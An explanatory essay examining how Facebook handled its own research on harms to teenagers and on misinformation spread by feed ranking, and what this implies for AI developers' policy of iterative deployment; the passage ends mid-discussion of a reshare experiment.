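# How social media companies handled their own research on harm, and what it implies for AI developers

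## The Facebook Files and the question they raise for AI

The Facebook Files are a series of articles that the Wall Street Journal began publishing in September 2021. The reporters worked from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. Much of the material is research by Facebook's own employees on how its products affected teenagers, public debate and countries at risk of ethnic violence. The employees had reported their findings to managers. Lawsuits have since forced the release of more documents, so outsiders can often trace a finding about harm from the study to the decision that followed.

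The Facebook Files raise the question of what an AI developer does when the use of its product reveals harm. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, releases AI systems in stages so that problems appear in use and it can correct them before the next release, a policy it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI gains ability gradually, today's system is similar enough to tomorrow's to learn from, and a developer that watches real use will find failures that no theory predicted. If ability arrives in one jump, the paper argues, those lessons are much less useful, and it makes sense to treat each system with outsized caution. OpenAI once took this second view, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now takes the gradual view and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

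There is decent evidence that using models reveals problems. After two years of giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

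But the policy also assumes that the developer acts on what it learns, even when it loses users, revenue or time by doing so. OpenAI's pause is a mild test of that assumption, because the model was in internal use and no customer had to give it up. Facebook is a harder test. It constantly changed its products, measured the results and paid people to look for harm, and some of the remedies could reduce engagement (measured use such as time spent, visits, comments and shares). If its managers mostly acted on the findings anyway, the assumption looks reasonable. If not, a policy of learning from use needs some outside force to make developers act on what they learn.

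### How attention becomes revenue

Meta charges most of its users nothing and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 98%. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. For the second quarter, Meta (2026) reported 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price. Together, these increases imply growth of about 28%, close to the 27% by which advertising revenue grew. Ads appear among the posts and videos, so Meta tends to show more of them when people spend more time looking.

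Feed ranking strongly influences that time. Facebook has far more posts to show a user than anyone will read, so software ranks them. In simplified form, it predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each post, multiplies each likelihood by a weight employees chose, adds the results to get the post's score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

The choice of weights strongly affects which posts rank highest. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports that when Facebook added emoji reactions such as "angry" and "sad", it gave them five times the weight of a like. In an invented example, one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reaction, so it scores 20 + 5 × 1 = 25 points. A second post has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reaction, so it scores 10 + 5 × 4 = 30 points. The second post ranks higher because it is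 more likely to anger people, although nobody at Facebook set out to promote anger.

Better predictions also keep people in the app longer. Meta (2025) credited its recommendation systems with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, and a 10% rise on Threads, its text app.

Facebook tries out product changes with A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen users of a changed version with users of the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change. One test can measure both harm and engagement, so a manager considering a safety measure may see its benefit alongside the visits it would lose. The two measurements are rarely equally good, however, because the software logs every visit automatically, while a change in how people feel usually shows up only in a survey that a fraction of them answer.

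Meta acknowledges the conflict in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. It warns investors that updates to its products, including ones meant to provide "safe, positive, age-appropriate experiences", have reduced time spent and some measures of engagement. The filing gives no figure for the loss, and companies list risks generously in such documents because shareholders can sue over omissions. Meta also reports that bad publicity, including over users' well-being, has at times hurt engagement and advertisers' demand, and that it sometimes gives up short-term results for a better product. An advertising business therefore has reasons both to fix harms and to leave them alone, and only its individual decisions can show which ones it acted on.

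### Who looked for harm

At Facebook, user researchers interviewed and surveyed people about their experience, data scientists analysed logs of behaviour and ran experiments, and integrity teams studied and tried to reduce harms such as misinformation, abuse and incitement. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that the staff who studied Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app, came from data science, marketing and product development, and that many had a background in computer science or psychology. In 2019 and 2020 they used focus groups, online surveys and diary studies. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to Facebook's records of how long each person had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there. Few outside scientists could have done a study like the 2021 one,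 because Facebook held the data.

The researchers could recommend a change, but executives decided whether to launch it. A 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited their research on teenagers, but they had a harder time getting colleagues to take the work seriously. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," one former researcher told Wells and colleagues.

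### What Haugen copied and how it came out

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation and later worked on counter-espionage. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is a conversation between Haugen and the Journal reporter she worked with. In it, she said their contact began the day Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team. The company had built up that team after the 2016 US election, and she took its end as a sign that the leadership had lost faith in the work. In 2021 she moved to Puerto Rico, learned that company rules did not allow her to work from there, and left Facebook in May. She spent her last three weeks searching the company's internal systems, often well outside the area of her own job. She had never worked on Instagram, but one document she found was a slideshow that Instagram's leaders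 had shown to Zuckerberg. Horwitz came to Puerto Rico for part of this time. He said he had not asked her to take documents, but agreed that he had been pushing her.

GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* reports that Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents of internal Facebook material, dating from 2016 onward. The material includes research reports, chat threads and presentations. Since October 2023, anyone who registers can search it.

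The Journal opened its series on 13 September 2021 and ran the article on Instagram and teenage girls a day later. On 29 September, according to a list by Tech Policy Press, it published documents from the research on teenagers. Haugen then revealed her identity on the television programme "60 Minutes" and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Her lawyers gave Congress thousands of pages, and a group of 17 US news organisations, including CBS News, reviewed redacted copies. She also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that receives Meta's financial reports.

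Frances Haugen told senators in her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) that Facebook repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and people's safety and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". In a reply collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Facebook complained of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and denied that it systematically ignores research with inconvenient findings. The word "consistently" is the hardest part of Haugen's claim to establish from a leak, because she chose the documents in a hurry and already believed that something was wrong. Problems that Facebook found and fixed without an argument would probably have left fewer documents that a critic would copy.

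Later evidence came from lawsuits by states and private plaintiffs. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, their lawyers could demand material on topics that Haugen never searched. By April 2026, two juries had found against Meta. In August, the company reached an agreement with state attorneys general and booked a $9.89 billion charge for it.

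### How far to trust each kind of evidence

A full internal document is the best evidence of what Facebook knew and what it then did, because a reader can check the method, the sample and the authors' own doubts. But how much weight the document carried inside the company may be unclear. A former integrity employee told Platformer that most of the leaked files are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal network, where anyone could comment on anything, often with little knowledge of the decision under discussion. Redaction adds to the problem, because without a name or job title a reader cannot tell whether the writer was in charge of the decision or had no part in it.

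Sworn testimony comes next. Witnesses can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, opposing lawyers or legislators can press them, and lying is a crime. But witnesses have interests and faulty memories, and some speak about matters they know only from reading. Haugen had direct knowledge of the work on misinformation, but her account of Instagram rested on other people's research. Executives' statements to legislators can also be accurate and still leave out what matters. Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in March 2021 that research showed social apps "can have positive mental-health benefits", when his own staff had been reporting on the harms for more than a year.

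A leaked slide is weaker evidence than either, because slides leave out qualifications. The best-known line in the Facebook Files, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", came from a 2019 slide that summarised research on girls who already had such issues. Someone who sees only the slide will think the line describes all teenage girls.

Quotations in a plaintiff's brief, the document in which the suing side argues its case, are weaker evidence than slides. The words are usually genuine, but the lawyers who picked them want to win and may cut a sentence before its qualification or leave out a colleague's objection. If a court has sealed the original, nobody outside the case can check the quotation against it. A long quotation with a date, an author and a named recipient deserves far more weight than a four-word phrase.

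Verdicts and settlements rank last for this purpose, despite the attention they attract. Jurors hear both sides and see documents in context, so a verdict is serious evidence on the question the court put to them, but that question is usually narrow. The Los Angeles jury, for instance, found Meta and Google liable for the depression and anxiety of one woman who had used social media as a small child. It did not have to decide whether Meta's managers had generally acted on their research. Meta disputes the outcome and plans to appeal, and NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* quotes its position that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Outsiders learn even less about the facts from a settlement, because the amount a company will pay to end a case depends on the cost of further trials and the risk of a larger award as well as on what the documents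 contain.

### Fixes, cosmetic patches and suppression

A fix is a change that reaches most affected users by default and measurably reduces the harm found. A cosmetic patch is a change that a company announces as a remedy, but that few people use or that barely reduces the harm. Suppression means stopping, withholding, rewording or deleting research because of what it shows or might show.

Whether a change is a fix or a cosmetic patch depends on whether it is on by default, what share of the affected users it reaches, and how much the measured harm fell. Suppose researchers at a video app find that 20% of its teenage users wake at night to check notifications. If the company switches off night-time notifications for every under-18 account, and an A/B test shows the figure falling to 8%, the change is a fix.

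Now suppose the company instead adds a "quiet hours" switch to the settings menu and issues a press release, and 2% of teenagers turn it on. Even if the switch works just as well for them, the overall improvement is 2% of 12 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point. The figure stays close to 20%, so the switch is a cosmetic patch. It would be suppression if a manager read the draft study, cancelled the follow-up survey and told the team to take the 20% figure off the slides in case a reporter saw it. A company can suppress the research and also release the switch.

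The test can be applied to Project Daisy, Facebook's experiment with hiding the number of likes on posts. In 2020, employees told Zuckerberg that overall measures of well-being had not changed. Senior executives still argued for a launch, partly because they thought the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared, and Facebook released the feature as an option in May 2021. By this test it was a cosmetic patch, although Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that it did little to change how users felt.

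Suppression is harder to prove because it depends on motive. Companies also withhold research to protect users' privacy or trade secrets, or because the study was poor. When two senators asked for Facebook's research on young people in August 2021, the company sent a six-page letter without the studies and said it kept them confidential to encourage "frank and open dialogue" among staff. That may have been true, but confidentiality also served the company's interests. Calling such a case suppression requires evidence of the motive, such as a message from the person who made the decision.

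Some findings led to none of the three outcomes. Managers read the research, considered a change and left the product as it was. Refusing to act on research can do as much damage as suppressing it, but the research stays on file, where a colleague, a court or a leaker can find it later.

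## What Instagram's surveys of teenagers measured

The line about one in three teenage girls comes from a survey that Instagram's researchers presented to colleagues in November 2019. Fairplay's *Research on Instagram and teens*, a campaign group's summary of the leaked studies, puts the sample at 22,410 users. Facebook later published the presentation, with its own comments on each slide, as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* (2019). The comments explain how the researchers arrived at the one-in-three figure.

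The researchers began with a list of 22 "hard life moments", including sleep problems, loneliness and body image issues. They asked each person whether six of these, chosen at random, had happened to them in the past 30 days, in life generally and not just on Instagram. Anyone who said yes to at least one then answered follow-up questions about a single problem, including what effect Instagram had had on it. The five possible answers ranged from "made it a lot better" to "made it a lot worse". For the slide, the researchers merged these into better, no impact and worse.

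A girl therefore counted towards the body image result only if she drew that question, said yes to it, and then drew it again for the follow-up. Fewer than 150 teenage girls met all three conditions. Of these, 22% said Instagram had made the problem better and 45.5% saw no impact, which leaves 32.5% who said it had made the problem worse.

The 32.5% figure covers only girls who had body image issues in the past month, so the share of all girls who said Instagram made those issues worse is lower. For example, if 500 girls in a hypothetical group of 1,000 had body image issues, 32.5% of them would be about 163 girls, or 16% of the whole group. That share would be about 10% if 300 girls had issues and about 23% if 700 did. It would reach one in three only if every girl had them. According to Fairplay's summary, more than half of all users in the survey had body image issues, and teenagers had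 them more often than adults. The share of all girls was therefore probably at least one in six, provided the sample was anywhere near typical.

Even if the 150 answers had come from a random sample, the margin of error on the 32.5% figure would be about 7.5 percentage points either way. The sample was not random, and the researchers did not correct for differences between the people who answered the survey and those who ignored it, so the real uncertainty is larger.

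### Facebook's reply

On the day the Journal's article appeared, Instagram's head of public policy wrote in *Using research to improve your experience* that "we stand by this research" (Newton, 2021). Twelve days later, Facebook's head of research published a more combative response, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021). She objected that the "one in three" figure did not mean a third of all girls. She added that on 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, all but body image, girls who had the problem more often said Instagram had made it better than worse. Her post gives these figures for girls with each problem; where she left out the "worse" share, it is the remainder.

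| Problem | Made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

This is a good answer to the claim that Instagram is "toxic" for teenage girls in general. The researchers had told their colleagues the same thing. According to Fairplay, they first said in their summary that Instagram was more likely to make things better than worse, and only then gave the result on body image.

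But the reply does not refute the body image result. Instagram making one girl feel less lonely does not help another who feels worse about her body, and a company can keep the first effect while working on the second. In its comments on the slides, Facebook accepts that body image and social comparison (judging oneself against other people's looks, wealth or success) are "important issues for users".

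The reply also relies on a kind of evidence that Facebook dismissed when the result was unwelcome. In its comments on the slides, Facebook repeats that people's opinions cannot show what Instagram causes. If so, the 57% of sad girls who credited Instagram prove no more than the 32.5% who blamed it for their body image. Some of the reassuring figures also come from very few people. Fewer than 200 people of all ages answered the follow-up question on how bad their experience of suicidal thoughts or self-injury was, so the 38% in the table probably describes a few dozen girls.

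The body image exception has a similar weakness. With 150 answers, chance alone could produce the gap between 32.5% and 22%, so this survey cannot establish that Instagram worsens body image for more girls than it improves. The concern is harder to dismiss after a February 2021 Facebook survey of 50,590 people in ten countries about appearance. Fairplay reports that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their looks with other people's on Instagram, and 37% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. These are shares of all the teenage girls surveyed, including those with no existing problem.

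### The other surveys of 2019

Facebook also ran broader surveys in May and October 2019, which six school districts suing Meta and other companies describe in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The company asked 30,000 Instagram users about bad experiences on the app, measuring how many people had each kind and how intense it was. The researchers concluded that the reach of these experiences was "quite high", and that teenagers had significantly more of them than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas. The brief quotes no percentages for individual problems, so "quite high" is hard to interpret. The comparison between age groups is more useful, because a general tendency to complain in surveys could explain the difference only if it were stronger among teenagers.

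A separate study looked only at users aged 13 to 17. It combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with an online survey of 2,503, split almost evenly between the United States and Britain. The researchers asked which of a list of feelings the teenagers had had in the past month and whether any had started on Instagram. In testimony quoted by the plaintiffs' brief, the study's author gave these results:

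- 41% of those who had felt unattractive said the feeling started on Instagram;
- 39% of those who had felt they must create a perfect image said so;
- 24% of those who had felt not good enough said so;
- 10% of those who had felt sad or depressed said so;
- 6% of those who had wanted to kill themselves said so.

These percentages are too high. Facebook (2019) points out in its comments on the slides that the calculation left out every teenager who had had one of the feelings but said none had started on Instagram. The company estimates that this alone roughly doubled the results, so the 41% would be nearer 20%. The author testified that the team had tried to make the sample representative, but the researchers could email only users whose addresses were up to date.

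Facebook also recalculated the most alarming result as a share of everyone surveyed. Sixteen teenagers, or 0.6% of the sample, said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. The company rounds this to 1%. The correction is fair, and 16 people are too few for a precise estimate. But Wells and colleagues reported that about 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day, so even half that rate would mean tens of thousands of them had had such thoughts.

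The survey's best-known finding was that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. According to Facebook's comments, that figure applied only to Britain. Raychoudhury said that in the United States, eight in ten teenagers reported that the app made them feel better about themselves or had no effect. Another slide, which reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, was based on the focus groups. Researchers had recruited most of the 40 teenagers in those groups because they struggled with problems such as poor body image or low mood. The slide described the reaction as "unprompted", although the moderators' guide included a question on how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

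### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. His team wanted to count what users themselves found harmful, whether or not it broke the company's rules. In 2021 it helped create a survey called BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The Record puts the sample at about 238,000 users. Each person answered questions about five problems chosen at random from 22 and could say that a problem had occurred in the past seven days, longer ago or never. The middle option discouraged people from saying an old incident had happened in the past week just to report it.

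Béjar later told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week. That description is too strong, because the 22 problems in the survey included seeing too many adverts and the app freezing. The figures for particular problems are more informative. Among girls aged 13 to 15 who answered the question, 27.4% had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys the same age.

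The same email contained a mistake about denominators much like the one behind the trouble over "one in three". It said that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Béjar (2023) explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that company researchers had given him percentages of only those users who reported at least one bad experience. In this age group 54.1% had done so, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%, which matches the corrected figure of 13% he later gave the Senate. The same calculation reduces the email's figure for negative comparison from 39.4% to about 21%.

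The corrected 13% is still the strongest result in any of these surveys because it is based on reports of events, not on opinions about cause such as whether Instagram worsened a girl's body image. A girl who says a stranger propositioned her on Instagram may misremember the date or judge the message differently from someone else, but the app's part in it needs no further proof.

### Why blame does not establish cause

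To know whether Instagram made her feel worse, a girl would have to know how she would have felt without it, which she can't observe. Without Instagram, she might have compared herself with classmates or models in magazines and felt just as bad. She may also have read that Instagram harms girls and adopted that as the explanation for her own feelings.

Unhappiness can also affect how teenagers answer. In the survey of 2,503 teenagers, those dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say Instagram had hurt them. Facebook notes that struggling teenagers also answered differently about the rest of their lives, so they may judge most things more harshly. The app may instead harm these teenagers most, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

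Teenagers can also underestimate an app's harm. Someone who sleeps badly because she scrolls late at night may blame school, and someone who enjoys an app may not notice which activities it replaces. Self-reported blame can therefore overstate or understate the real effect, and researchers can't tell which from the answers alone.

Matching surveys to records of use, as Facebook did in 2021, measures time spent more accurately than surveys alone, but it cannot show whether Instagram makes people lonely or lonely people use Instagram more. Researchers can establish the direction of cause through random assignment. In a deactivation study, they ask randomly chosen people to stop using a platform and compare them with people who continue.

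### What happens when people quit

*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises an early four-week experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook and compared them with 1,081 others. Those who deactivated it spent more time with friends and family, watched more television and reported better well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the study ended.

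A far larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), reported two experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election, one on each platform. The experiments involved about 35,000 people in total, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). In each, one group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the other for only the first week, so comparing the groups shows the effect of five extra weeks away. Participants rated their happiness, depression and anxiety, and the researchers combined the ratings into one index.

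Leaving Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Few people would notice changes this small in their own lives. If 100 people were ranked from the worst emotional state to the best, the Facebook effect would move a person in the middle past about two others, and the Instagram effect would move her past one or two.

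However, an average can hide a larger effect on a minority. If nine in ten people gained nothing from leaving Instagram, the remaining tenth would have to gain 0.41 standard deviations each to produce the same average. That would move a person in the middle of a line of 100 past about 16 others. The experiment does not show that this happened, but in an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that women under 25, the participants most similar to the girls in Facebook's surveys, accounted for the Instagram effect. The finding needs to be replicated, because researchers who compare many subgroups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

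The study has other limits as evidence about teenagers. Its participants were adults, and they knew whether they had quit, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Leaving Facebook may also have helped more than usual because the study took place in the tense weeks before an election. Still, the results point in the same direction as those of the earlier experiment and of a small pilot that Facebook itself ran in 2020.

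### The dispute over teenagers

Researchers who believe social media harms many teenagers cite several kinds of evidence. Jean Twenge, a psychologist whose work links social media to harm among some children, stresses how severe the cases can be, including depression that needs treatment and self-harm that leads to hospital. Angela Guarda, who directs an eating disorders programme at Johns Hopkins, told Wells and colleagues that social media played a role in the illness of about half her patients. Doctors see only people who are already ill, so her estimate is weak evidence about the average user, but it helps show how social media affects the most vulnerable.

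Studies that follow teenagers over time add some support. According to an expert report cited in the plaintiffs' brief, teenagers who spent three to six hours on social media at ages 13 to 16 had a 60% higher risk of problems such as anxiety and depression at ages 14 to 17. For those who spent more than six hours, the risk was 78% higher. If 10 in 100 light users developed such problems, a 60% increase would mean 16 in 100. Because social media use was measured first, the later problems are less likely to have caused it, but something earlier, such as trouble at home, could still have caused both.

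Sceptics answer that the link is often weak and that people misjudge how long they spend online. Facebook's executives often cited studies from the Oxford Internet Institute that found little correlation between social media use and depression. Digital Wellbeing, a site that collected the leaked slides, also argues that they are no "smoking gun" because they do not establish cause. Other explanations for teenagers' distress remain plausible. Pew Research Center (2025) notes that people often link the rise in poor mental health among young people to the pandemic or poverty, while some officials, including the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy, point to social media.

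Sceptics and critics can both use the deactivation results. Sceptics can argue that a shift of one or two places in a line of 100 people cannot explain a national crisis, while critics can argue that a small average improvement across millions of users adds up to a large benefit, especially if most of it goes to young women. More data from adults will not resolve the disagreement, because it is partly about whether a small average effect is a small problem.

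Experiments on individuals are also limited because when one girl leaves Instagram, her classmates stay, and she may miss their plans and jokes. If the whole class left, she would lose much less. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to quit could therefore understate the benefit of a change that reached everyone. They could also miss benefits that a whole group gets from being connected.

"Social media" may be too broad a category. Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (2026) found that teenagers mostly use all three apps for fun and connection, but that their experiences with messaging, screen time and cyberbullying vary by app. Facebook's researchers had similarly concluded in 2020 that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on rival apps because Instagram focused on bodies and lifestyles. Andrew Przybylski, who led the Oxford studies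 that Facebook often cited, complained that outsiders could not study the app's "active ingredient" without the companies' data.

The experiments suggest that quitting affects at least some people but does not greatly change the typical adult's mood. It is still unclear whether Instagram has damaged the mental health of teenagers as a group.

### How strong a warning managers had

Managers did not need to settle that dispute before acting, because deciding whether to investigate further or change the product requires much less evidence than a scientific claim about the causes of depression. By early 2021 they had several large surveys, with different questions and samples, in which teenagers fared worse than adults and girls reported particular trouble with appearance. Each survey had faults, but no single fault explains the whole pattern. Facebook was also unusually well placed to resolve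 the main doubt, because it could run A/B tests on its own users.

The warning about body image was strong enough to require experiments and to justify trying inexpensive remedies while they ran. It did not support telling parents that Instagram causes depression in a third of girls, or assurances that the app was harmless.

The case for acting on unwanted sexual advances was much stronger and did not depend on further research into causes. Béjar sent his figures to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. His email also explained why the company's usual statistics had not revealed the problem. Only 1% of users with a bad experience reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of those reported cases, or two in every 10,000 bad experiences. The rate is low partly because bad experiences included technical problems, such as a frozen app, that users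 would not report as abuse. But many of the experiences that upset users broke no rule, so managers who judged safety by the amount of rule-breaking content would have missed them.

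## How feed ranking spread misinformation, and which changes were accepted

The people who worked on Facebook's feed had better evidence than the researchers who surveyed teenagers, because their A/B tests could measure how much a proposed change reduced false or abusive material and how much it reduced engagement. Managers' decisions on these proposals therefore show unusually clearly what they would give up to reduce a harm.

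### Why Facebook changed the feed in 2018

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less throughout 2017, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company's data scientists never fully explained the decline. Their best guess was that professionally made video, which people watched without responding, had crowded out posts by friends. Some feared that users would eventually leave.

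In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He said research showed that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company said less about its other motive, a decline in engagement. Both motives could have been sincere, and an employee combined them in a training video, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

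Employees had just over a month to decide how many points each kind of response should earn. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, employees surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they valued. They also used experiments to predict how much extra likes or comments would increase people's posting. The points therefore partly reflected how well each kind of response kept people posting, and did not depend on whether a post was true.

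The change served Facebook's business goals. Hagey and Horwitz reported that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. They also reported that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal research note described by Metz listed time spent on the feed and revenue among the gains.

### How the points favoured an angry post

The first version gave one point for a like, five for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a comment with roughly five or more different words. Facebook measured the feed's success in these points, and the ranking software estimated which posts would earn the most. In this invented example, 100 people see each of two posts.

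| Response | Points each | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 30 likes, 30 points | 8 likes, 8 points |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 2 emojis, 10 points | 6 emojis, 30 points |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 1 reshare, 5 points | 4 reshares, 20 points |
| Long comments | 30 | 1 comment, 30 points | 4 comments, 120 points |
| Total | | 75 points | 178 points |

The angry post scores more than twice as high as the calm one, even though it gets 22 responses and the calm one gets 34. Most of the gap comes from the long comments, and the ranking gave insults as many points as condolences.

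Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were: 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. If responses from friends count in full and every response to the angry post comes from a stranger, that post's score drops from 178 to about 53, below the calm post's score.

Predicted reshares could reverse the order again. A part of the formula called downstream MSI ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Suppose this adds 40 points to the angry post and 2 to the calm one, so the angry post now leads by 93 to 77. If all six of its emojis were angry faces and Facebook stops counting them, it loses 9 points (30 × 0.3) and still leads. If Facebook removes the downstream points instead, the calm post leads.

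### What Facebook's researchers found

In a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a researcher warned that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of other popular publishers. This was a correlation, and a controversial subject may attract both clicks and angry comments. But BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had already complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in better treatment, but his complaint also reflected badly on BuzzFeed's own work, which makes it more credible.

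Political parties described the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Hagey and Horwitz add that the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, and the Polish figure is only the team's estimate, but parties in several countries gave Facebook similar accounts.

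Data scientists also found that misinformation, abuse and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Later research supports this finding. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), by a team of academics and Meta employees, traced about a billion posts that Americans reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false mostly passed from friend to friend in long chains, while other posts spread mainly from Pages (the public profiles of celebrities, publishers and brands) straight to their followers. This is partly because Facebook penalised Pages and groups that repeatedly shared false posts but did not penalise individual users in the same way.

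In 2016, a Facebook researcher studying German political groups found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined an extremist group. The tools were actively sending people to these groups, but some would have found them anyway, so the figure is not the share that Facebook radicalised. By 2018, employees were making a similar case about the whole platform. The Verge quotes a slide from that year: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness."

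### Which remedies managers accepted

Facebook could already demote a suspect post by cutting its score, for example in half. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that in 2019 a data scientist discovered why this sometimes failed. An average post scored a few hundred points, but the formula had no upper limit and a few posts scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. Integrity staff therefore had good reason to change how posts earned points.

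In early tests, false content spread less when posts about politics and health got fewer ranking points for predicted reshares. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. For the posts it covered, the change was a fix, because it applied by default and reduced the harm in tests. But it depended on software to recognise those posts, and staff working on countries at risk of violence noted that the software missed many political posts there.

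Removing the points from all posts would have avoided that problem. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed this to Zuckerberg. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it but did not think "we could go broad", and added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That condition was hard to meet because the change worked by removing interactions that counted towards MSI. Hagey and Horwitz do not give the size of the expected loss, either in their article or in the parts of Stepanov's memo they quote. Facebook extended the change only in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

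In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. His data scientists had made much the same argument more than two years earlier.

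Feed ranking at first counted an angry emoji as five likes, and from 2018 as four. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, abusive posts and low-quality news. A proposal to lower the value of several emojis was stopped at the last minute, after a worldwide launch had been planned. A staff member later wrote that the "voice of caution" had won by refusing to treat one emotion differently from another. There was some reason for caution, since, as one employee pointed out, posts that make people angry can be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

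In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Metz found that staff had asked the communications department whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The fix came about three years after employees first suspected the problem, and neither account names who had blocked it.

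Staff who dealt with politicians may also have influenced which feed changes Facebook accepted. According to a leaked Facebook memo, the public policy department took part in reviewing significant feed launches, and the reviews often focused on how a launch would affect politicians and major news sources. Employees commonly complained that openly political considerations entered these decisions.

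**Long reshare chains.** In April 2019, a data scientist proposed showing fewer "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Unlike fact-checking, Facebook can do this in any language without judging whether a post is true. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, listed "proven effects" on misinformation and inflammatory content. It announced a one-month test in most of the countries at highest risk, excluding the United States, with 1% of users in each of three test groups and 1% in the control group. Facebook would limit how fast posts could spread through reshares for one group, rank deep reshares lower for another, and remove the downstream points from the feed ranking for the third.

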